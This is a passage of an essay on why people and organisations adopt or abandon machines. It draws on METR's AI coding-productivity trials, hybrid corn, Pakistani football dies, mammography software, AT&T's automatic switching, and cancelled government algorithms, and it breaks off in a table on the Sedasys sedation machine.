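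The developers did not have to use the AI, so anyone who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped using it. Yet 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and someone may prefer 71 minutes of easier work to 60 minutes of harder work. Continuing to use Cursor may therefore not have been a mistake, although the developers were wrong to believe that it had saved them time.

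The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code the AI generated, and three quarters of them said they read every line. The support agents were about as selective, following 38% of suggestions, and they became 15% more productive. Unlike a support agent, a developer may spend a long time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its code before she can reject the result. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted everything and did the work himself.

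The developers also had a fair idea of where AI was useful. They said it helped most with unfamiliar work, and there is moderate evidence that it slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Although they were wrong about whether AI made tasks longer or shorter, they were good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

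### Why experience didn't correct them

A developer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. She could compare her average time with AI to her average time without it, but tasks vary a great deal. Working back from the study's confidence interval, and measuring times on a logarithmic scale, the typical error in such a comparison is roughly

*0.62 × √(1 ÷ number of tasks with AI + 1 ÷ number of tasks without AI).*

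A 19% slowdown is 0.17 on the same scale. Each developer did about 15 tasks, or roughly eight with AI and eight without, so the typical error in one developer's comparison is 0.31, nearly twice the size of the effect. The table shows how often a developer with perfect records would wrongly conclude that AI made her faster if it slowed everyone down by 19%.

| Tasks with AI and without it | Hours of work, at two hours a task | Chance that AI looks faster |
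|---|---|---|
| 8 of each | 32 | 29% |
| 20 of each | 80 | 19% |
| 70 of each | 280 | 5% |

Few people would keep such records, and memory is a poor substitute. The developers probably stayed optimistic because they started with high expectations and their experience was too ambiguous to change them. Their average estimate of the time saved moved only from 24% to 20%. Noise alone doesn't explain their optimism, because it would also have led some of them to overestimate the slowdown.

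Those expectations were reasonable. Experts who were told about the study's design also predicted that AI would cut the time, by 39% for those in economics and 38% for those in machine learning. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task in the summer of 2024 and estimated that AI features made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The METR developers were probably an exception to a general rule, and they couldn't tell.

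Bigger effects are much easier to notice. If AI doubled a developer's speed, the same formula gives a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion after about five tasks of each kind. Workers' opinions of a tool should therefore be more reliable when the tool makes a larger difference to them.

### Later results, and developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now seemed to be faster with AI, although both new estimates could be due to chance.

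| Trial | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers its new figures unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which he couldn't use AI. If developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understates its benefit.

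METR did run its repeat trial, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem when it reports that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate. METR (2026) estimates that such selection effects involve a minority of developers and tasks. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also put some people off.

Developers who refuse to work without AI clearly value it, but it may not make them faster. Most developers in the first trial had kept using a tool that slowed them down. METR's argument that its new figures are too low also relies partly on developers' beliefs about which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial is a reason to be wary of those beliefs.

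Still, the developers are probably right about some of these tasks. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The developers in the first trial misjudged a 19% slowdown, but a tenfold difference is easy to notice without careful records. They had also been roughly right about which kinds of work suited AI, which is the judgement developers used to decide what to hold back.

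The tools have improved greatly since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot did not measure how much people gain over working by hand.

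METR has also studied AI's effect on a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers estimate the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that they tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Even so, the slowdown found in early 2025 does not necessarily apply to today's developers. That trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down.

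### Reported and measured savings

Surveys of workers usually find larger benefits than experiments do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, how AI affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much it increased the value of their work, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

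Workers can accurately report that AI makes them several times faster even when it adds little to the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on an analysis without AI. With AI, the analysis takes her 30 hours, and she uses the other 10 to build an interactive display of her data, which would have taken 90 hours by hand. She has done 130 hours' worth of work in 40, so she can say that she is more than three times as fast. But if the display is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the value of her work has risen by only 10%. She would never have built the display without AI, so counting all 90 hours as a saving exaggerates how much AI has helped.

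Some answers were probably too high by any definition. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public results of two of these people and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their answers because they knew about the first trial, though they may have adjusted too far. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

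The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, and it used an AI model to estimate salaries.

Scientists report large time savings too. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Many of the people who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI, but the main problem with the estimate is that each scientist had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

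The METR developers show how wrong such a guess can be. A developer who made the same error after spending 40 hours on tasks with AI would think the work would have taken 50 hours by hand, and would report saving 10. It would really have taken about 34, so she would have lost six. There is no evidence that scientists misjudge AI this badly, and they have much better tools than the developers had. But a reported saving of seven hours can't by itself rule out a smaller saving, or even a loss.

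Scientists could also overestimate the time they save by forgetting the time they spend checking outputs. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that they lose some of their productivity gains to this checking. Faster work at one stage also doesn't always lead to more finished research, because scientists who produce ideas faster may not be able to test them any faster. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

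Usage records give a better picture of what scientists do with AI, but not of what they gain from it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that they take more care where it matters, although the records miss any checks they made outside ChatGPT. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this forecast doesn't measure AI's actual effect.

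It is hard to say how much workers now overstate their gains from AI. Most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain part of the gap between measured and reported gains. As far as METR knows, its first trial is the only study that both measured people's gains in real work and asked the same people to estimate them. Retrospective answers in METR's survey provide a loose check. The median respondent thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown, but the survey mostly covered different people doing different work.

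### What makes a benefit easy to see

Workers can get fast feedback on a machine's suggestions and still not know whether the machine helps them overall. A developer learns within minutes whether the AI's code runs, and a support agent learns within seconds how a customer reacts to a suggested reply. Both can use this feedback to reject bad suggestions. But the developer gets no feedback on how long the task would have taken by hand, and the agent gets very little on small changes in quality.

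A visible comparison probably matters more. The hotline staff had one in every case, because they could compare the score with the call and the family's records. A hiring manager can compare her impression of an application with the test, but she can't compare the person she hired with the person she didn't. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the jobs differ in many other ways and no one has varied these conditions in a single experiment.

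Bearing the consequences of an error doesn't seem to be enough to make workers notice it. The developers spent their own time on the slower tasks and still didn't notice the delay, though they were paid hourly, so it cost them no money. The hotline staff corrected many errors that would have harmed other people's children. They may have been careful because they were answerable for their decisions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found accountability reduced automation bias. Someone with more at stake has more reason to look for errors, but still lacks the comparison needed to tell whether the machine helps.

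An employer can create the comparison that a single worker lacks. One developer would need to do 140 tasks, about 280 hours of work, to detect a 19% slowdown with reasonable confidence, but 35 developers could split those tasks and finish in a day. If the developers refused to work without AI, the employer could introduce the tool to one team at a time, as the support company did, and compare teams that have it with teams that don't yet.

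## Why organisations adopt machines that work, and some that do not

An employer who has measured what a machine does for its workers still has to decide whether to buy it. On paper this is easy. AEI, a US think tank, describes the textbook advice in a piece on telephone switchboards: a firm should invest when the expected gains exceed the costs of adoption. In practice, it adds, adoption depends on how the technology fits into the firm. Putting the two points together, an organisation adopts a machine when

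*expected gain > price of the machine + cost of reorganising around it,*

where the person who decides does the counting.

A machine's actual performance affects this decision only through the gain that the decision-maker expects, and the decision-maker may ignore costs and benefits that fall on others. Suppose a firm is considering a program that costs £60,000, plus £70,000 for retraining staff and changing the firm's records. The program would be used for three years and would actually save £50,000 a year. The last row of the table covers a worse program that would save only £30,000 a year.

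| Situation | Gain counted | Cost counted | Decision | Gain minus full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager counts everything correctly | £150,000 | £130,000 | adopt | £20,000 |
| She expects savings of only £40,000 a year | £120,000 | £130,000 | reject | £20,000 |
| Her bonus depends on this year's results | £50,000 | £130,000 | reject | £20,000 |
| The program is worse, but a grant covers its price | £90,000 | £70,000 | adopt | −£40,000 |

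The common view holds in the first row and fails in the other three.

### Hybrid corn and hybrid maize

Farmers have provided some of the best evidence that adoption follows performance. Hybrid corn is a cross between genetically different plants that yields more than either parent. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s, much earlier in Iowa than in Alabama. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described its spread in each area with an S-shaped curve:

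*share of corn acreage = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × t))),*

where *t* is the year, *a* sets the starting date, *b* the speed and *K* the ceiling, which is the share of acreage that hybrids eventually reach. If *b* is 1, an area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling. If *b* is 0.5, it takes eight.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) attributed most of the differences between areas in the adoption of hybrid corn to profit. Southern farmers started late largely because nobody had good seed to sell them. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most.

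Once hybrid corn seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on better land. A farm with 100 acres yielding 50 bushels each would harvest at least 750 extra bushels, while one with 20 acres yielding 20 bushels each would harvest at most 80. The share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids differed for the same reason. By 1959, hybrids covered almost all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

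Griliches also argued that farmers, like software developers, notice a large gain sooner than a small one. Farmers had an advantage over developers because almost all of them still planted some of the old corn the first time they tried hybrid seed, and could compare the two in the same season.

Profit may not fully explain adoption. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch attributes the later adopters' decisions to the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936, and the corn's continued spread to improved varieties. Griliches himself accepted that education or social standing might determine which farmer in an area adopted first. He also admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which slowed adoption. But adoption was also slow on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor.

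Kenya looks like a counterexample, because many farmers there did not use hybrid maize and fertiliser even though these raised yields and profits by 40% to 100% in field trials. The farmers probably knew about hybrid maize, since about 90% of the households in one long-running survey had planted it at some point. Suri (2011) argues in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* that the average gain is misleading because farmers' benefits and costs vary so much, and that those with low net returns don't adopt.

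Suri's 2009 working paper estimates that hybrids raised yields by 60% on average, but by close to nothing on many farms. It describes three groups of farmers:

- Most of those with high returns planted hybrids every season.
- Those with net returns of about zero switched in and out. At least 30% of households changed from one survey to the next, although the overall share using hybrids hardly moved.
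- A small group would have gained the most, about 150%, but never planted hybrids. They lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser.

The seed company charged the same price across the country, but for that last group, getting hold of the seed was expensive. These farmers may have been right to turn down the technology, even though it would have worked very well in their fields.

Nobody observed what the non-adopters would have harvested with hybrids, so these returns come from a model. The model assumes that farmers know their own returns and choose accordingly, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Suri also cites an experiment by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson which suggests that some Kenyan farmers fail to buy things they would profit from. Offering them fertiliser at harvest, when they had money, rather than at planting raised its use by 17%, about as much as halving the price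 would have. Some farmers may know that fertiliser works but not buy it because they can't hold on to the money until planting.

### Workers who hid a good machine from their bosses

A farmer who decides what to plant also sees the harvest. In a factory, the owner usually decides whether to adopt a machine, but the workers see how it performs, so the owner may depend on what they tell him.

Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, encountered this problem in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year. A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. The researchers invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet by using the densest known arrangement of pentagons. It cuts total costs by about 1%. The average profit margin was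 8%, so this saving would raise a typical firm's profit by more than a tenth.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, expecting them to take it up quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The die worked, and one of the city's largest firms, which had not been given one, had bought 40 in 15 orders.

When the researchers asked the other owners why they weren't using the die, the most common answer was that their employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they learned to use it, so their pay would fall while the savings went to the owner. Some cutters told the owners that the die was no good. The large firm that kept ordering dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

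Atkin and colleagues then tested whether pay was the obstacle. They reminded one group of owners about the die's benefits. They gave the other group the same reminder, explained the conflict of interest, and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each for showing the owner that they could use the die.

| | Reminder only | Reminder and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Firms not yet using the die | 13 | 13 |
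| Adopted within six months | 0 | 5 |

If the bonus had made no difference, all five adopters would have ended up in the bonus group by chance about one time in 50. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few firms, and only eight of the 13 accepted the offer. The bonus might also have worked only by drawing the owners' attention to the die, although Atkin and colleagues argue against this.

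The two bonuses came to $270 per firm, while the median firm stood to save about $413 a month. Most owners could have paid the bonuses themselves and recovered the money within weeks. Either the idea didn't occur to them or they thought changing how they paid people would be more trouble than it was worth.

### Mammography software that insurers paid for

Hospitals in the United States did the opposite of the football makers and adopted a machine that didn't help. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for a radiologist to recheck. US regulators approved it in 1998. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, under 5% used it at first. Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older Americans, then began paying more for mammograms read with the software, partly because too few radiologists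 were willing to read mammograms. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

Medicare paid roughly $7 extra per mammogram when a clinic used the software, and many private insurers paid over $20. A clinic that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year could therefore collect about $70,000 extra, whether or not the software found any more cancers.

It apparently didn't find any. One of the largest studies covered 323,973 women whose mammograms 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

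| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, though this is a subgroup result. The software was not assigned at random, so radiologists may have used it on harder cases. But a large benefit would probably still have appeared in at least one of these comparisons.

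Buyers had some reason to expect better, because in early laboratory studies the software marked a high share of the cancers on selected mammograms. But cancers are rare in a clinic. Even on the most optimistic estimates, the software would help a radiologist catch one extra cancer in 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly all the marks, and she will very likely sometimes dismiss a useful one.

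Most US facilities kept using the software despite negative studies. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) tested whether facilities used it less after these studies began appearing in 2007. In 2016, over 92% of US facilities with digital mammography still used it, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* Radiology Business reports that Medicare stopped paying separately for the software in 2017 and included the payment in the mammogram fee instead.

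Newer software does seem to help. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a randomised trial in Sweden in which radiologists supported by modern AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. Yet according to the review of AI in radiology that recounts the Medicare story, insurers are highly unlikely to pay extra for such tools again. If so, American clinics will have less financial reason to adopt software that works than they had to adopt the old software. They could still gain from saving radiologists' time, which a public screening programme like Sweden's also has good reason to value.

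### So-so automation

An employer can also pay the full cost of a machine, judge it correctly, and still get very little from it. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely raise productivity.

Suppose a task costs £10 by hand and £9.80 by machine, with equally good results. The employer has a reason to switch because it saves 20p each time, but the worker loses the whole £10 of work. If the machine did the task for £2, the worker would lose the same amount, but the employer would save £8, which could go into lower prices, higher profits or hiring people for something else. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about so-so machines, like the £9.80 one, because they displace people without creating much wealth to employ them elsewhere.

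Such machines also make wide use weaker evidence of quality. Every firm in an industry might adopt either the £9.80 machine or the £2 one, and the adoption figures would be the same in both cases, showing at most that the adopted machine was better than the alternative.

They might not even show that. Suppose the cheaper machine is an automated phone line that wastes 50p of each caller's time. Including that time, the machine costs £10.30, more than the person it would replace. The firm will still adopt it unless enough callers take their business elsewhere.

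Reorganisation costs ought to keep many so-so machines out. A firm that does the task 10,000 times a year saves £2,000 a year with the £9.80 machine. If reorganising costs £20,000, the firm takes ten years to break even. With the £2 machine, it would take three months. So-so machines should therefore be most common where a firm can install them without changing anything else.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

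Telephone companies could not simply replace their operators with automatic switches. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies how AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, replaced the operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

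The delay was partly due to performance. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it offered no real savings and no better service than operators did. The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. By then AT&T's engineers expected them to reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

The rest of the business had been built around the operators, though. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know the number. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories and sometimes new buildings. It also had to persuade regulators to approve new prices and teach the public to dial, which some customers resented. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, but the dial had only numbers, so someone had to come up with the idea of printing letters next to the digits.

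Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position may refuse a machine that does its own task more cheaply. Take two connected tasks, such as switching calls and billing for them. The cost of doing both is

*1 − (α ÷ 2) × (number of the two tasks done by machine) − β if both are done the same way.*

Here *α* is the saving from automating both tasks, and *β* is the benefit of having them match. If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15, the costs are as follows.

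| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both by hand | 0.85 |
| Switching by machine, billing by hand | 0.90 |
| Both by machine | 0.65 |

Automating the switching alone makes things worse, even though the machine is better at switching. A fully automated system is much cheaper to run, but the firm has to pay for every change at once, and in AT&T's case switching was connected to nearly everything. Whenever *β* is more than half of *α*, the firm will make the whole change or none of it.

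After AT&T had worked out how to reorganise an exchange, the size of the local market largely determined when each city got its machines. *Q* subscribers have *Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2* possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have over a billion. Ten times as many subscribers have about a hundred times as many possible connections, and manual switching became unmanageable in big cities long before it did in small towns.

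| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

The same machine was therefore worth adopting in Chicago but not in a small town, and AT&T seems to have got this roughly right. Some small independent companies did install Strowger's switches early, in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard at night and the alternative to the machine was sometimes no service.

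AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and its regulators let it charge more when it invested more. This gave it a reason to buy machines sooner, so regulation does not seem to explain its slowness. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and did not close its last manual one until 1976, and Australia closed its last in 1991.

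Hybrid corn spread much faster partly because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross apply the same distinction to AI, following Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. A program that flags fraudulent card payments fits into a bank's existing work. But a retailer that wanted to use AI to ship goods before customers ordered them would have to redesign its whole business, so it might reject even a very accurate prediction program.

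### Hurricane forecasts

Almost all the conditions at the US National Hurricane Center favour adopting models that work. The centre checks each of its forecasts against what the storm did, and within days it can check every model's forecast of the same storm in the same way. Forecasters already consult many models, so adding one requires little reorganisation, and they have no financial incentive to use a bad one.

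AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the centre has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare. The forecasters adopted AI models almost as soon as they had proved accurate, whereas the telephone exchange waited 30 years for its first AT&T machine.

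The centre adopted the model but did not rely on it fully. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's forecasts with the centre's official ones, which its staff write after looking at all the models. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the AI model alone predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. This resembles the experiments in which people using an AI more accurate than they were did worse than the AI alone.

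The comparison covers part of one season, and the forecasters couldn't have known that this model would do so well. They may reasonably want to see it perform well in a few more unusual storms before they defer to it. But if even these users, who get excellent feedback, give a good model too little weight, organisations with worse feedback have little chance of weighting one exactly right.

### Firms' use of AI

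Most firms deciding whether to use AI have no records comparable to the centre's. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Firm size strongly predicted use.

| Size of firm | Share using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Small (10 to 49 employees) | 17% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 55% |

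Large firms may use AI more often than small ones partly because, as with the telephone exchanges, reorganising costs them more in total but less per employee, so it pays off sooner. Some of the gap may also come from how users are counted, since a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If each team independently had a 10% chance of using AI, 19% of two-team firms and 57% of eight-team firms would count as users.

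Companies also find it easier to buy AI than to benefit from it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios report on what executives say about AI at work, Peck (2026) found that most companies had given their workers AI tools but had not worked out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company got for it. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that individuals report being more productive while their companies see no results. He said AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

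The telephone model would predict this for a firm that automates one task and leaves the connected ones alone. But we would also see it if the workers were overestimating their gains, as the software developers did, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from Elliott's observation. Some of Peck's other sources think that companies need to reorganise, but they are consultants who earn money by helping companies do so.

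The financial figures are ambiguous too. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, points out that profit margins and revenue per worker have been flat at large US companies outside the biggest technology firms, and concludes that AI has not paid off financially there. Flat margins could also mean that competition has forced companies to pass the gains on to customers, or that the gains are still small compared with everything else that affects profits. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies bought AI because they had seen it pay off.

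Some companies hold back from adopting AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works on average. Banks worry that they would be liable if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. One such purchase could cost a bank more than it earns from many correct ones, so caution may be sensible.

Others may be adopting AI for reasons that have just as little to do with performance. Boards are pressing chief executives to show a return on AI, and a recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders for failing to "make the jump into AI". The figure may be too high, since he recruits executives himself. But a manager who thinks she could lose her job for moving too slowly will count keeping it as a benefit of buying AI, whether or not the purchase helps the company.

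## Why organisations and workers abandon machines

If companies buy AI because their boards demand it, some will end up with AI that doesn't work. The common view is that they will then drop it. Researchers have collected cases of abandoned machines, but those cases alone can't test this prediction. Suppose organisations use 1,000 machines that work and 1,000 that don't, and in one year they drop 10 of the working machines and 50 of the faulty ones. They would still be using 95% of the faulty machines, but a list of the dropped machines would make abandonment look closely tied to performance, because five in six of them were faulty.

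### Cancelled government algorithms

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found them by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. The systems did jobs such as predicting crime, flagging benefit fraud and scoring families for the risk of child abuse. Most cancellations had more than one cause.

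| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
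| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, but they played a part in only half the cases. Officials could hold these doubts without having measured anything.

Another 18 of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans, mainly on facial recognition, in places that may never have used the technology. If they never used it, they can't have abandoned it for performing badly. Effectiveness was a factor in 13 to 31 of the other 43 cancellations (30% to 72%), depending on how many of the bans also cited it.

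Governments cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use. In 17 of these cases journalists had criticised the system, and in 18 a government review or a legal challenge led to the cancellation. Officials seem to have rarely stopped a running system just because they noticed it was failing. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits, ran for nearly four years. According to Redden and colleagues, it continued even though reviews, press coverage and legal challenges had made the damage clear.

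The German state of Baden-Württemberg behaved much more as the common view predicts. It invited outside researchers to evaluate a predictive policing system during a trial, before it had come to depend on the system. Their review informed its decision not to go ahead.

Performance seems to matter less in a larger collection of cases. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system, 77 of them after deployment. Performance problems contributed to 23 of the 91 decisions, and ethical concerns to 81.

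This difference partly reflects how the cases were labelled. Half of the ethical cases involved bias or discrimination, and a facial recognition system that keeps misidentifying black women is also performing badly for them. But privacy and security concerns came up just as often, and greater accuracy wouldn't resolve those. A Dutch court ruled that a system for detecting benefit fraud violated human rights, and the government could not have fixed that by making the system better at detecting fraud. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) note in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that a more effective surveillance system could still violate civil rights. People who object to being watched may even object more strongly to a system that does it well.

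The 91 cases make up about 4% of the database, so few of these publicised incidents led to a documented abandonment. The true share is probably higher, because organisations often drop systems quietly and some of the entries don't concern a working AI system. Still, the figure is not evidence that a machine's public failure usually ends its use.

### How campaigns bring systems down

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against. Owners or authorities had abandoned 24 of them (60%), counting any system dropped in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases from many fields, so this percentage does not estimate how often such campaigns succeed. Their timelines are more informative because they show what happened just before each decision.

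Oregon was four years into piloting a tool to screen reports of child abuse when the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools. Two weeks later, the state decided to stop using it. The tool is very unlikely to have got worse in those two weeks. The story may have told officials something new, or it may only have made it more embarrassing to keep using the tool. A US senator also contacted the department with questions about racial bias.

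Publicity mattered for small faults too. Some users of the video-call service Zoom noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one of their complaints went viral.

In most cases, the owner chose to stop using the algorithm. Few explained why in public, but those who did often cited the harm it had caused. Organisations have good reason to give a respectable motive, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had other motives, such as pressure from shareholders. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state agreed to settle a case about an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care.

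Owners can also repair a system. After its sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, Epic released a second version with entirely different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Repair is a sensible response to poor performance, but it is missing from the common view that people either use a system or drop it.

Some systems come back after their owners appear to have dropped them. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases for this reason. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest. Counting such cases as abandonment can change a study's results a good deal.

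### A chatbot that gave bad advice

Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, is a fairly clear case of a machine dropped for poor performance. Johnson and colleagues describe how activists reported on social media that it was giving people harmful advice. The association's head of communications accused one activist of lying but withdrew the accusation after other users protested, and the association dropped the chatbot.

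Even here, poor performance may not have been the only cause. The association had recently fired its telephone helpline staff, which gave people a reason to test the chatbot and publicise what they found. An equally bad chatbot might have lasted longer if it had not replaced anyone.

### A sedation machine that too few hospitals bought

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, sedated patients with propofol during examinations of the gut and monitored their breathing, heart rate and responsiveness. A nurse or gastroenterologist could run it without an anaesthetist in the room. Ethicon began selling it in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016.

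By some measures Sedasys worked. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a medical review, reports that it caused fewer adverse events than the usual combination of two other sedatives, and that patients and clinicians were more satisfied with it. A Seattle hospital used it in more than 8,000 procedures, and the hospital's head of gastroenterology said in AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* that it had increased efficiency and patient satisfaction. He said Ethicon had described its decision as purely economic.

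The economics were bad mainly because clinics had to pay for the sedation equipment but not for an anaesthetist. AORN, a US association of surgical nurses, quotes Carl Noback, a doctor at a company that supplies anaesthetists. He said a clinic typically gets one payment covering the procedure and the sedation equipment, while an anaesthetist charges a separate fee.

| Who gives the propofol | Separate fee | Cost to the clinic per patient | Total |
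|---|---|---|---|
| An anaesthetist | $600 to $2,000 | none | $600 to $2,000 |
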